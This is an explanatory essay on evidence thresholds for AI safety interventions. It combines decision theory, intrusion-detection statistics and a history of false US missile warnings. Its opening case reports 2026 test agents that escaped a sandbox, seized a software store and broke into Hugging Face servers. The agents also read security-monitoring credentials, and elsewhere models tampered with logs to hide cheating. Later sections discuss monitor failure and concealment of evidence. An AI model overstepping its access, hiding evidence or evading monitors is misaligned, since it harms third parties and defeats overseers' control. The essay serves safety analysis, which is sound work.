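# When to trigger AI safety interventions: confirmed evidence or earlier warnings

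## What sets off a safety intervention, and what counts as early or late evidence

An AI safety intervention is a step that people or automatic controls take to limit or stop an AI system because it may cause harm. Interventions range from keeping fuller logs to ending the development of a model. Each one needs a rule, or at least a judgement, about how much evidence is enough to trigger it. Some researchers and policymakers would wait for confirmation that something has gone wrong, while others would act on forecasts and early signs, knowing that many will turn out to be false alarms.

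OpenAI faced a small version of this choice while running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a probe of many machines in search of one that answers. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), staff traced the traffic to the agents, which were using a shared software store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

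Two weeks later, between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

It is less clear whether a stop on 27 June would have prevented the breach. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. An earlier stop followed by the same repair might have delayed the breach by only a few days.

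### Triggers and the two ways they fail

A *trigger* is an observation that sets off a safety intervention under a rule fixed in advance. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, but people judged it on the spot. After the breach, the company began work on a framework that assigns a response to each severity level, which would turn some alerts into triggers.

A *tripwire* is a trigger tied to one specified capability, behaviour or event. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the word only for capabilities, such as the ability to advise a non-expert on producing a chemical or biological weapon. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches such a capability. Security engineers also set tripwires for events, such as the use of a decoy password that no legitimate program has reason to use.

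*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to pause development if it identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", and recommends adding clear thresholds so that the decision to pause is unambiguous. Without thresholds, the promise does not define exactly what would trigger a pause.

Any trigger can fail in two directions:

| | The trigger fires in time | The trigger does not fire, or fires too late |
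|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Correct intervention: the operator prevents or limits the harm | False negative: the harm goes ahead |
| **There is no danger** | False positive, or false alarm: the operator pays for a needless stop | Correct restraint: useful work continues |

ExploitGym agents are assigned to hack, so a port sweep by one of them is weaker evidence of trouble than a port sweep by an agent told to fill in a spreadsheet. A rule that stopped every run on such a sign would produce many false positives. False negatives are easy to overlook when an alert eventually comes. OpenAI shut the tests down in response to an alert on 19 July, but the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so for Hugging Face this counts as a false negative.

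The *intervention window* is the time between the first usable sign and the moment when acting no longer prevents the harm. The window was two weeks counting from the alert of 27 June to the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data, and more than six weeks counting from late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Its length depends heavily on which signs count as usable, and signs look clearer in hindsight.

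### Interventions from cheap to drastic

What a false alarm costs depends on the step it sets off. In rough order of cost, with the summer of 2026 as the example:

1. **Extra logging.** Nothing stops, and the price is storage and attention. After the breach OpenAI extended automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training runs and tests.
2. **Holding one action.** A person or a second model checks a risky command before it runs. OpenAI has an automatic reviewer in its customer products, but the ExploitGym agents ran without it. When the company later applied it to records of the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.
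3. **Stopping one agent or one run.** The operator loses some computing time and an unfinished result. The on-call staff decided against this step on 27 June.
4. **Withdrawing a model.** By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models involved and had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
5. **Halting development.** On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the intrusion, and of models derived from it. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
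6. **Alerting a government.** Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

The order is not strict. Filing a police report was far less of a burden for Hugging Face than halting training was for OpenAI. Alerting a government belongs near the drastic end because the company cannot take the alert back or control what the government does next.

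Some interventions are also unavailable in some cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download. In other cases, an intervention is available but causes harm itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the advice to "just switch it off" assumes operators can spot the danger in time, locate it in components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. If hospitals or payment networks have come to depend on a system, shutting it down may create such a hazard, so acting on a false alarm could cause serious harm.

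Because some interventions are much more disruptive than others, a *two-step trigger* lets a warning start a mild, reversible measure but requires confirmation for the more disruptive one. A related approach shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes further and proposes that any member of staff who fears an imminent and extreme risk could set off a first halt. To resume training, the technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is tolerable.

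### How early, and how well confirmed

People often describe the choice of trigger as one between lagging and predictive evidence. A *lagging indicator* is a sign that appears only after the harm, or the event that causes it, has happened. A *predictive warning* is a forecast or early sign that harm is becoming likely. Both terms describe when evidence appears, not whether it is credible. *Verified evidence* is evidence that at least one independent source or method has confirmed, and it can arrive early or late.

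A trend forecast is early, unconfirmed evidence. For example, a forecaster might extend the past growth of AI capabilities and conclude that a dangerous ability will arrive next year. Such forecasts can be uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically. Others can check a forecaster's data and past record, but they cannot confirm the prediction until the date arrives.

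A replicated capability test is just as early and much better confirmed. Suppose a company finds that its model can guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon, and an outside team repeats the test with the same result. Nobody has been hurt, and the finding no longer depends on one team's result. Karnofsky calls tests this difficult "limit evals" and acknowledges that success in a controlled test does not prove that the model would raise the risk outside it. Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably act anyway, because no remaining practical test could settle the matter.

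Evidence that arrives late can still be weak. The 19 July alert concerned unusual requests to OpenAI's identity and access management systems. By then, agents were far inside OpenAI's infrastructure, but the alert alone did not establish that, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's responders confirmed the breach a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left with an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, which it had announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had traced the intrusion to the same source using separate records. This was very strong evidence, but it came a week after the intrusion had ended.

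Evidence is also early or late only relative to a particular event. Confirmation that model weights have been stolen comes after the theft, which no intervention can now undo, but before the thief has used the model to attack anyone, so it is a well-confirmed predictive warning of that harm. The alert of 27 June was likewise late for one event and early for another. It came a day after agents seized administrator rights in the software store and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, is late evidence that a safeguard has failed and early evidence of what may follow.

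Warning scales can blur the distinction between early and late evidence. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method from military intelligence in which an "indicator" is something to watch for, such as unexpected network connections, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it is happening. Their scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to level 5, where control mechanisms have broken down. Level 2 can mean either isolated incidents with deployed systems or several research findings that converge on the same indicator. An incident is late evidence and may rest on a single account, while the research findings are early evidence and support one another. An official who hears only "level 2" can't tell which has happened, though the two may call for different measures.

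### Evidence that is hard to fake

*Hard-to-fake evidence* is evidence that chance, error or an interested party cannot easily produce or suppress. A second source is not always enough. Two sensors with the same fault can agree on a danger that does not exist, a known problem in nuclear warning systems, and two reports can rely on the same mistaken log. Better evidence is a record that the suspect cannot alter, kept by someone with no stake in the answer, or a result that would be hard to stage. The matching credentials in July met much of this standard, since Hugging Face kept its own records and had no reason to protect OpenAI.

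Outside attackers have the most obvious motive to hide evidence, by deleting the traces of a theft. They may also want to fake evidence, because if one easily produced alert is enough to shut down a valuable service, anyone who can produce it can force a shutdown. A rival company or state could do the same, or exaggerate a competitor's dangers while concealing its own.

Developers also have reasons not to disclose failures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on how this happened. Disclosure does not entirely solve the problem. In a long published account of its failure, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI was judging its own fix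 on a case whose outcome it already knew.

An AI system can corrupt the evidence about its own behaviour even if it isn't hostile to people, so a log it can rewrite is poor evidence that it behaved well. OpenAI found that after cheating on a test, its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide it from the evaluator. Axios reports that during the July intrusion, agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

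Capability tests have a related weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A pass is harder to fake than a failure, because a model ordinarily cannot do a task that is beyond its ability unless it can steal the answers. The ExploitGym agents tried to steal them, though breaking into a company to do so takes much of the skill the test was meant to measure.

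### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

People who favor waiting for confirmed evidence point to the burdens of intervention and the weakness of forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote and disagree with, argue that estimates of the risk from advanced AI mean little because no past data exist to calibrate them. Acting on such estimates can entrench measures that do not work. Repeated false alarms also wear out the people who must respond, and they may then ignore an alarm that matters. If a trigger requires hard-to-fake evidence, a rival cannot easily set it off, and a company that accepted it in advance will struggle to dispute it.

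The argument for acting early is that confirmation may come too late to prevent harm, as it did for Hugging Face. Stopping the source at that point prevents further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a precautionary shutdown can respond to a warning signal before anyone understands the underlying problem. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected the warnings. They also argue that requiring proof before regulating can prevent that proof from being collected, because the companies facing regulation hold much of the evidence and gain from delay.

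The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy", which leaves room for reversible steps that impose little burden. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to uncover evidence, not to restrict the technology. The real conflict is over burdensome, hard-to-reverse measures when the harm may also be irreversible and it may be too late to act by the time anyone can confirm the danger.

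## What decision theory says about acting early and waiting for proof

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, treats this conflict as a comparison of costs. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit and a needed stop averts a loss of L units, net of whatever the stop itself costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. An operator who stops pays 1 if there was no danger, which averages out at 1 − p. An operator who carries on loses L if there was, which averages out at pL. Stopping is cheaper when pL exceeds 1 − p, which rearranges to:

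p > 1/(1 + L)

No single standard of proof suits every intervention, because the right one depends on how the harm from a missed danger compares with the harm from a needless stop. If a missed danger would do 9 times as much harm, the operator should act once the probability of danger reaches 10%. If it would do 999 times as much, 0.1% is enough. If it would do only a quarter as much, the operator should wait for 80%.

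Doctors, forecasters and engineers all use versions of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability threshold for treating a patient as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) calculates a threshold of 20% for a flood when missing it is four times as bad as a false alarm. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, describes a variant in which protection costs C whether or not the storm comes, so the forecaster's client should act when the storm's probability exceeds C/L. This is the same rule, except that L now includes the cost of a needed stop. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the warning comes while collapse is still unlikely, because a collapse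 costs far more than a closed road.

The rule gives wrong answers if p and L describe different events. If p is the probability that a model can help an amateur build a weapon, L is the average harm from a model with that ability, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. If p is the probability of an attack, L is the full harm of an attack. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent.

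### Base rates

A warning rarely comes with a value of p attached. The operator has to work it out from how often the signal fires in dangerous and in safe cases, and from the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are dangerous. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(danger, given an alarm) = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 runs of an AI agent are dangerous. An early signal fires in 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the safe ones. It gives 900 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only 1.8% of its alarms are true. A late signal fires in 60% of the dangerous runs and 0.01% of the safe ones. It gives 600 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 86% of its alarms are true, but it misses 400 dangerous runs, compared with 100 for the early signal.

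Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expects that at that rate nobody will care when the alarm goes off. Monitors for AI agents have the same problem. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were under attack.

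People tend to neglect base rates when they judge such cases by intuition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer.

An operator can be right to stop on an early signal even when most alarms are false. If an alarm has a 1.8% chance of being real and the only alternative is to do nothing, stopping is the better choice under the threshold rule whenever L is above 55.5. The operator would still expect about 98 in 100 such stops to be unnecessary.

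### Three rules for the same million cases

Suppose the late signal arrives after half the loss has occurred, and stopping or holding a dangerous case adds no loss. Suppose also that the two signals are independent given the true state, so that among dangerous cases, and likewise among safe ones, knowing that one has fired doesn't change the probability that the other fires. The operator can choose among three rules.

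**Stopping on the early signal** produces 49,950 false alarms, with a loss of 1 each, and misses 100 dangerous cases, with a loss of L each. The total loss is 49,950 + 100L.

If the operator waits for the late signal, false alarms produce a loss of about 100. The operator stops 600 dangerous cases after half the loss has occurred, which adds 300L, and misses 400, which adds 400L. The total loss is about 100 + 700L.

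**A two-step trigger** uses the early signal to start a hold and the late signal to turn that hold into a stop. Each hold adds 0.1 to the total loss but prevents any loss from danger until the late signal is due. The late signal also stops cases that are not on hold. The 49,950 false holds add 4,995 to the total, and the false stops add about 100. Of the 900 dangerous cases on hold, the late signal confirms 540, and the operator releases the other 360 at full loss. Of the 100 dangerous cases not on hold, the late signal stops 60 at half loss and misses 40 at full loss. The total is about 5,095 + 430L.

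| Expected cost | L = 10 | L = 50 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal | 50,950 | 54,950 | **99,950** |
| Late signal | **7,100** | 35,100 | 350,100 |
| Two-step trigger | 9,395 | **26,595** | 220,095 |

Waiting and the two-step trigger cost the same when 270L = 4,995, or L = 18.5. The two-step trigger and the early stop cost the same when 330L = 44,855, or L is about 136. Waiting is therefore cheapest when L is below 18.5, the two-step trigger when L is between 18.5 and about 136, and the early stop when L is above about 136.

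The two-step trigger uses more information than the early stop, but it can still do worse because it releases 360 dangerous cases that the second signal doesn't confirm. When the stakes are high enough, requiring a second signal does more harm than the needless stops it prevents.

Doctors face the same three options when a test could settle a diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order the test between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. In the example, with L at 50, a hold is the best of the three options when the probability of danger is between about 0.7% and 4.3%. After an early alarm that probability is 1.8%, which falls inside the range.

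### Changing the assumptions

The base rate matters most. If dangerous cases are ten times rarer, L has to be about ten times larger to justify the same rule:

| Dangerous cases | Late signal is cheapest below | Early signal is cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | L = 185 | L = 1,360 |
| 1 in 1,000 | L = 18.5 | L = 136 |
| 1 in 100 | L = 1.8 | L = 13.5 |

The timing of the late signal matters nearly as much. If it arrived before any loss had occurred, the hold would prevent no additional loss, and waiting would be better than the two-step trigger at every value of L. If it arrived only after the whole loss had occurred, acting on it alone would prevent nothing, but it could still confirm a hold, and holding would be better than doing nothing once L exceeded about 9.

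The two-step trigger also helps only if the hold does little harm and prevents much of the loss. If a hold does more than about 45% as much harm as a needless stop, the two-step trigger is never the best rule. If half the loss still occurs during the hold, as it might with an agent that has already copied its credentials elsewhere, the two-step trigger is always worse than waiting for proof.

The comparison also slightly understates the case for stopping early, because it assumes no one acts on the late signal when the early one is absent. Using the late signal as a backstop adds about 95 in losses from false alarms and avoids 30L in other losses. With the backstop, acting early becomes the option with the lowest total loss at about 125 instead of 136.

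Real signals rarely have fixed error rates. The early signal's 5%, for example, depends on its cutoff. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the two-threshold model leads doctors to test too little when the model treats a test's accuracy as fixed, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. An operator who can adjust the cutoff for confirming a hold would therefore find holds worthwhile over a wider range than the example suggests.

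Operators can often wait more than once. *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, by Regnier and Harr, replaces the choice between preparing and not preparing with a choice between preparing and waiting, repeated at each six-hourly forecast. Preparing later costs more, but the forecasts improve. The decision-maker should prepare only when the cost is below pL minus the value of waiting for the next forecast. Regnier and Harr's *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006) estimates that planning around future forecasts saves up to 8% compared with applying the simple rule at each forecast.

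Being able to respond faster can also reduce false alarms. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, finds that for some regions that need 48 to 72 hours' notice of a hurricane, each six hours cut from that requirement can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. Likewise, an AI developer that can shut down a run in one minute can wait for better evidence than one that needs a day.

### Evidence that accumulates

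Each signal in the example gives a single yes or no, but monitoring often produces a stream of readings that shift at some unknown moment. Quickest change detection is the problem of noticing that shift soon without constant false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) surveys the main results.

The earliest quality-control charts compared each reading with a fixed limit and forgot the ones before it, so they were slow to detect small but lasting changes. The statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at W₀ = 0 and changes with each new reading Xₙ:

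Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)])

Here f₀ measures how likely the reading is in normal operation, and f₁ how likely it is after the change. Suspicious readings raise the sum, ordinary ones lower it, though never below zero, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The logarithm is then Xₙ − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6, none of them remarkable alone, take the sum to 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3.

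Albert Shiryaev studied the case where the operator knows roughly how likely the change is at each step. The best rule is then to keep updating the probability that the change has already happened, and to raise the alarm when that probability is high enough. In 1971, Gary Lorden formulated the problem without assuming that knowledge. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he set a minimum average time between false alarms and looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay. Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal.

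For rare false alarms, the average delay is approximately:

delay ≈ |log α| / D

In this formula, α is the false-alarm rate per reading, and D is the average evidence each reading supplies after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀). In the example above, D is 0.5, so allowing one false alarm per 1,000 readings means a delay of about 14 readings, and allowing one per million means about 28. Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of Shiryaev's rule on a shift of this size show a similar pattern. The average delay was 7 readings when the chance of a false alarm was 12%, and 28 readings when it was about 6 in a million.

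Extra certainty therefore adds fairly little delay when each reading is informative, but much more when the change is subtle. If the average moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, D falls to 0.005, and the delay at one false alarm per 1,000 readings grows from 14 readings to about 1,400.

The formula also gives the false alarm rate an operator must accept when the intervention window is short. An operator who must catch the larger shift within 10 readings has to accept a false alarm about every 150 readings, and no other analysis of the same readings can do much better. Missile-warning crews face a severe form of this limit because they have only minutes to decide.

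*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM as a trigger for AI oversight. The trigger would add up how far a model's behaviour has drifted from the validated version, subtract a small allowance at each step, and escalate in tiers. The proposal is sensible, but the proofs that CUSUM is optimal assume that the designer knows what readings look like after the change, which nobody knows for a kind of failure that has never happened.

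Detectors can fall well short of the theoretical limit even for familiar failures. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tried to detect the moment a language model starts making things up. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens (word fragments). The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those.

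### Voting among sensors

Adding sensors can reduce false alarms without adding delay. If the operator has three copies of the early signal that err independently, and stops a case when at least two of them fire, detection rises from 90% to 97.2% and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%.

All of this depends on the sensors failing for separate reasons. Suppose an error in the logs that all three read makes them fire together in 1% of the safe cases. That error produces 9,990 false alarms, more than the three would produce through independent mistakes, and adding a hundred more sensors that read the same logs would not remove any of them. If two copies of the early signal both have to fire to raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, 24.5% of alarms indicate real danger. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors lowers that to about 10%.

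A standard formula treats N correlated sources as equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ for language models making rough numerical estimates. Answers from different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent answers.

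A majority vote can be less accurate than a single good source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A company that asks several of its own models whether an agent is misbehaving should not count their agreement as several confirmations.

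Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat dependent sources as a single source. Each time a source reports again, their model of an intelligence analyst also revises that source's credibility and then reinterprets its earlier reports. This requires much more computation, but it prevents one mistaken informant from being counted three times when three agencies repeat the same story.

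### Hiding proof and provoking alarms

The calculations so far assume that nobody tries to influence the signals' error rates, but a rule that requires proof gives people a reason to hide it. Suppose developers, or the AI systems themselves, learn to conceal enough that the late signal catches 30% of dangerous cases instead of 60%. The loss from waiting is then 100 + 850L, and the loss from the two-step trigger is 5,095 + 715L. The loss from stopping early doesn't change. Acting early now has the lowest loss when L is above about 73, down from 136. An operator who keeps using the old figures will wait in cases where waiting is no longer the best choice.

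*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that an AI system differs from other engineered systems because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. The article also discusses a proposal to make shutdown the system's main goal and put that goal out of its reach. A weak system would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to break its containment would switch itself off. The shutdown would be a hard-to-fake sign of a dangerous capability, but it would protect people only if developers then stopped building stronger systems, which, as the article points out, no engineer can guarantee.

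A rule that acts on weak signs has the opposite weakness, because someone can trigger it on purpose. Suppose a rival or prankster sets off the early signal in another 5% of the safe cases. The loss from needless stops doubles to 99,900, and L now has to exceed about 272 before acting on the early signal gives the lowest total loss. An attacker may also cause false alarms as cover, since staff who see enough of them can come to ignore a real one. Axelsson cites an old piece of security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when guards are used to false alarms.

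Lowering the trigger threshold to counter concealment makes it easier to provoke false alarms. A two-step trigger reduces this conflict somewhat, because each false alarm then causes a hold, with a loss of 0.1, instead of a stop, with a loss of 1. A determined provoker could still keep a service on hold for a long time.

The absence of signals can also be evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply their model to the weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. On 26 November, American listeners picked up the last radio signals they attributed to the Japanese carriers. They then heard nothing more from the carriers, and analysts reported "No indications of any movement". But a fleet on its way to a surprise attack has more reason to keep silent than one in port, so the silence should have made an attack seem more likely.

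The same reasoning applies to gaps in an AI system's logs. If logs go missing in 1% of safe cases and 20% of dangerous ones, a gap raises the probability of danger in the worked example from 0.1% to about 2%, slightly more than the early signal does. A rule that treats such gaps as alarms removes much of the incentive to delete records. The rule still requires estimates of the two percentages, and an attacker who knows the rule could delete logs in safe cases too.

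### When nobody knows the loss or the base rate

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the most serious objection, which is that no past data exist to calibrate the inputs. The example assumed that 1 case in 1,000 was dangerous. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for an AI system permanently escaping human control, and estimates of L may differ by factors of thousands. A large enough guess for L also outweighs all the other inputs. In the example, once L passes about 9,500, stopping all 1,000,000 cases results in a lower total loss than stopping only those with an early alarm. A critic can fairly object that such a rule only restates what its user already believed.

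One reply is to work with ranges. Suppose an official believes that L is between 200 and 1,000, and that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 cases are dangerous. Those ranges are too wide to settle whether to hold or to stop at once, but they rule out waiting for the late signal, which never has the lowest expected loss within them. Two people who disagree about the numbers may therefore still agree to reject that rule.

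Another reply is to use minimax regret, a method that compares each rule with the best choice in hindsight and picks the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. If L could be anything from 10 to 200 in the original example, the method picks the two-step trigger. If the range extends to 500, it picks the early stop. The method still requires judgement, because the answer depends on the worst case that someone chooses to include.

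In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that scales up an irreversible technology, learns about its dangers before the regulator does, and may not bear the full harm. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale in each period, gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the firm privately learns. The cap changes as the regulator learns more. This answers part of the objection, because the regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows. But to set the cap, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful and a measure of how bad the harm would be.

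It might also be possible to improve the estimates. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI system that only makes predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. They acknowledge that even an honest predictor can be wrong if it has too little data or starts from bad assumptions, which is likely with unprecedented harms.

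The remaining reply is to keep options open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming, the ability to decide later has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs leaves out. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) quotes a definition of this "quasi-option value" as the gain from delaying a decision and learning in the meantime. In the worked example, at L = 50, the two-step trigger costs about 8,500 less than the better of the two rules without a hold, because it postpones the choice until the late signal is in.

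*Metis AI* (2026) draws on this work to argue that irreversible actions need a higher threshold. People usually use this argument to urge caution about AI, but it also applies to interventions. A pause of a few days keeps both options open, but a shutdown that scatters a research team, or a public accusation against a foreign government, may be as hard to reverse as the step it was meant to prevent.

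## False missile warnings in the United States and the cost of a second sensor

Nuclear retaliation is an extreme case of an irreversible intervention, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A president who launches on a false alarm starts the war that the warning system is meant to prevent, but waiting may mean losing the missiles in their silos and perhaps the means of giving orders. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US tried to manage these risks by checking warnings from one type of sensor against a second type, which took up minutes of the half hour or less available.

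### The warning chain

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, describes the warning sequence. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile itself minutes later. A solar reflection can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but there is no missile for the radars to track.

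The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, and to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and that centre's backup. Officers then work through up to three conferences:

1. **Missile display conference.** The duty officers at the four posts compare what they have. The conference ends when NORAD's commander judges that the data do or do not indicate a threat.
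2. **Threat assessment conference.** If a threat is possible, more senior people join, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They can order first steps to protect the forces, such as sending up an airborne command post.
3. **Missile attack conference.** If the threat persists, the president joins and decides whether to retaliate.

The chain works much like a two-step trigger. Bomber crews can start their engines on thin evidence because commanders can call a bomber back.

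Alarms rarely went beyond the first step, according to NORAD figures in Marsh's 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. Between 1977 and 1983, officers held 999 display conferences to evaluate possible threats, ranging from 43 to 255 a year, besides thousands of routine ones. They held only six threat assessment conferences, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the risk analysts Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) knew of no missile attack conference ever held in the United States.

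No attack came during those years, so every alarm was false regardless of sensor quality. The yearly count of possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the increase does not show that the equipment was getting worse.

### What set off the alarms

In October 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland that was working normally picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Staff quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The infrared satellites that might have contradicted the radar did not enter service until the 1970s.

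On 9 November 1979, engineers were running a test on NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated missiles somehow appeared on the live displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The satellites and radars showed no launches, and NORAD officers thought almost immediately that the warning was very probably false. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for it. Its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

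A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more, 200 according to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

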